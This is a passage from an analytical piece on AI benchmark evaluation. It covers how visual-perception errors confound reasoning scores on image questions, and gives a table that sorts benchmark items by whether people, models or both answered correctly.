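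### What image questions say about reasoning

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so errors were about twice as common per image question as per text question. The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate. If it combines all 18 models, most of those errors came from the weaker ones.

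These errors don't undermine the exam's own description, because it sets out to test basic tasks that include seeing. They matter more for image-based benchmarks whose names mention only reasoning. Suppose that a model has to read a picture correctly and then reason correctly about it, so that

accuracy = P(reads the picture correctly) × P(reasons correctly, given a correct reading).

One model reads 98% of the pictures correctly and reasons correctly on 80% of those. Another reads 80% correctly and reasons correctly on 98% of those. Both score 78.4%, although the second is much better at reasoning. If the evaluator gave them the same problems with all the visual facts in text, they would score 80% and 98%.

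If reasoning limits a model's score, more reasoning effort should help. On Humanity's First Exam, it helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Similarly, Beger and colleagues found that more reasoning effort alone barely improved o3's answers on images, while access to Python did improve them, probably because the model could use image-processing software. In both studies, then, a low score on image questions would be weak evidence of poor reasoning.

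A text description may leave out something important or reveal part of the solution, and ConceptARC's use of numbers for colors gave models new shortcuts. It may be better to keep the picture and first ask the model a few plain questions about what it shows. If the model describes the mugs correctly but still draws the wrong conclusion, its reasoning is probably at fault.

### Four possible outcomes for an item

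An evaluator with both sets of answers can sort the items by who got them right, counting people as successful if a clear majority chose the gold label. Each outcome has several possible explanations, so the outcome doesn't settle what an item measures. When people and models both fail, for example, the item may be hard or its label may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found faulty official answers in 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When only a model fails, its answer may still be right, as when two versions of GPT-5.6 gave valid alternatives in the Dutch word puzzles.

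| Outcome | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | Both have the ability; a clue gives the answer away; the model saw the item in training or used an unintended rule | Write new versions that change only irrelevant details, such as color numbers, and ask the model for its rule |
| Both fail | The item is hard; the gold label is wrong; the wording is ambiguous; one wrong option is very tempting | Have experts answer without seeing the label, then compare which wrong answers people and the model gave |
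| Only people fail | The model has more of the ability; people were rushed or lacked some knowledge; the label is wrong and the model has learned it | Give a new panel more time, have experts check the label and test the model on a fresh version |
| Only the model fails | The model lacks the ability; a shortcut broke down; it misread the picture or format; it slipped once; its answer is also valid | Read the answer, repeat the item several times, present it in another format and try easier versions |
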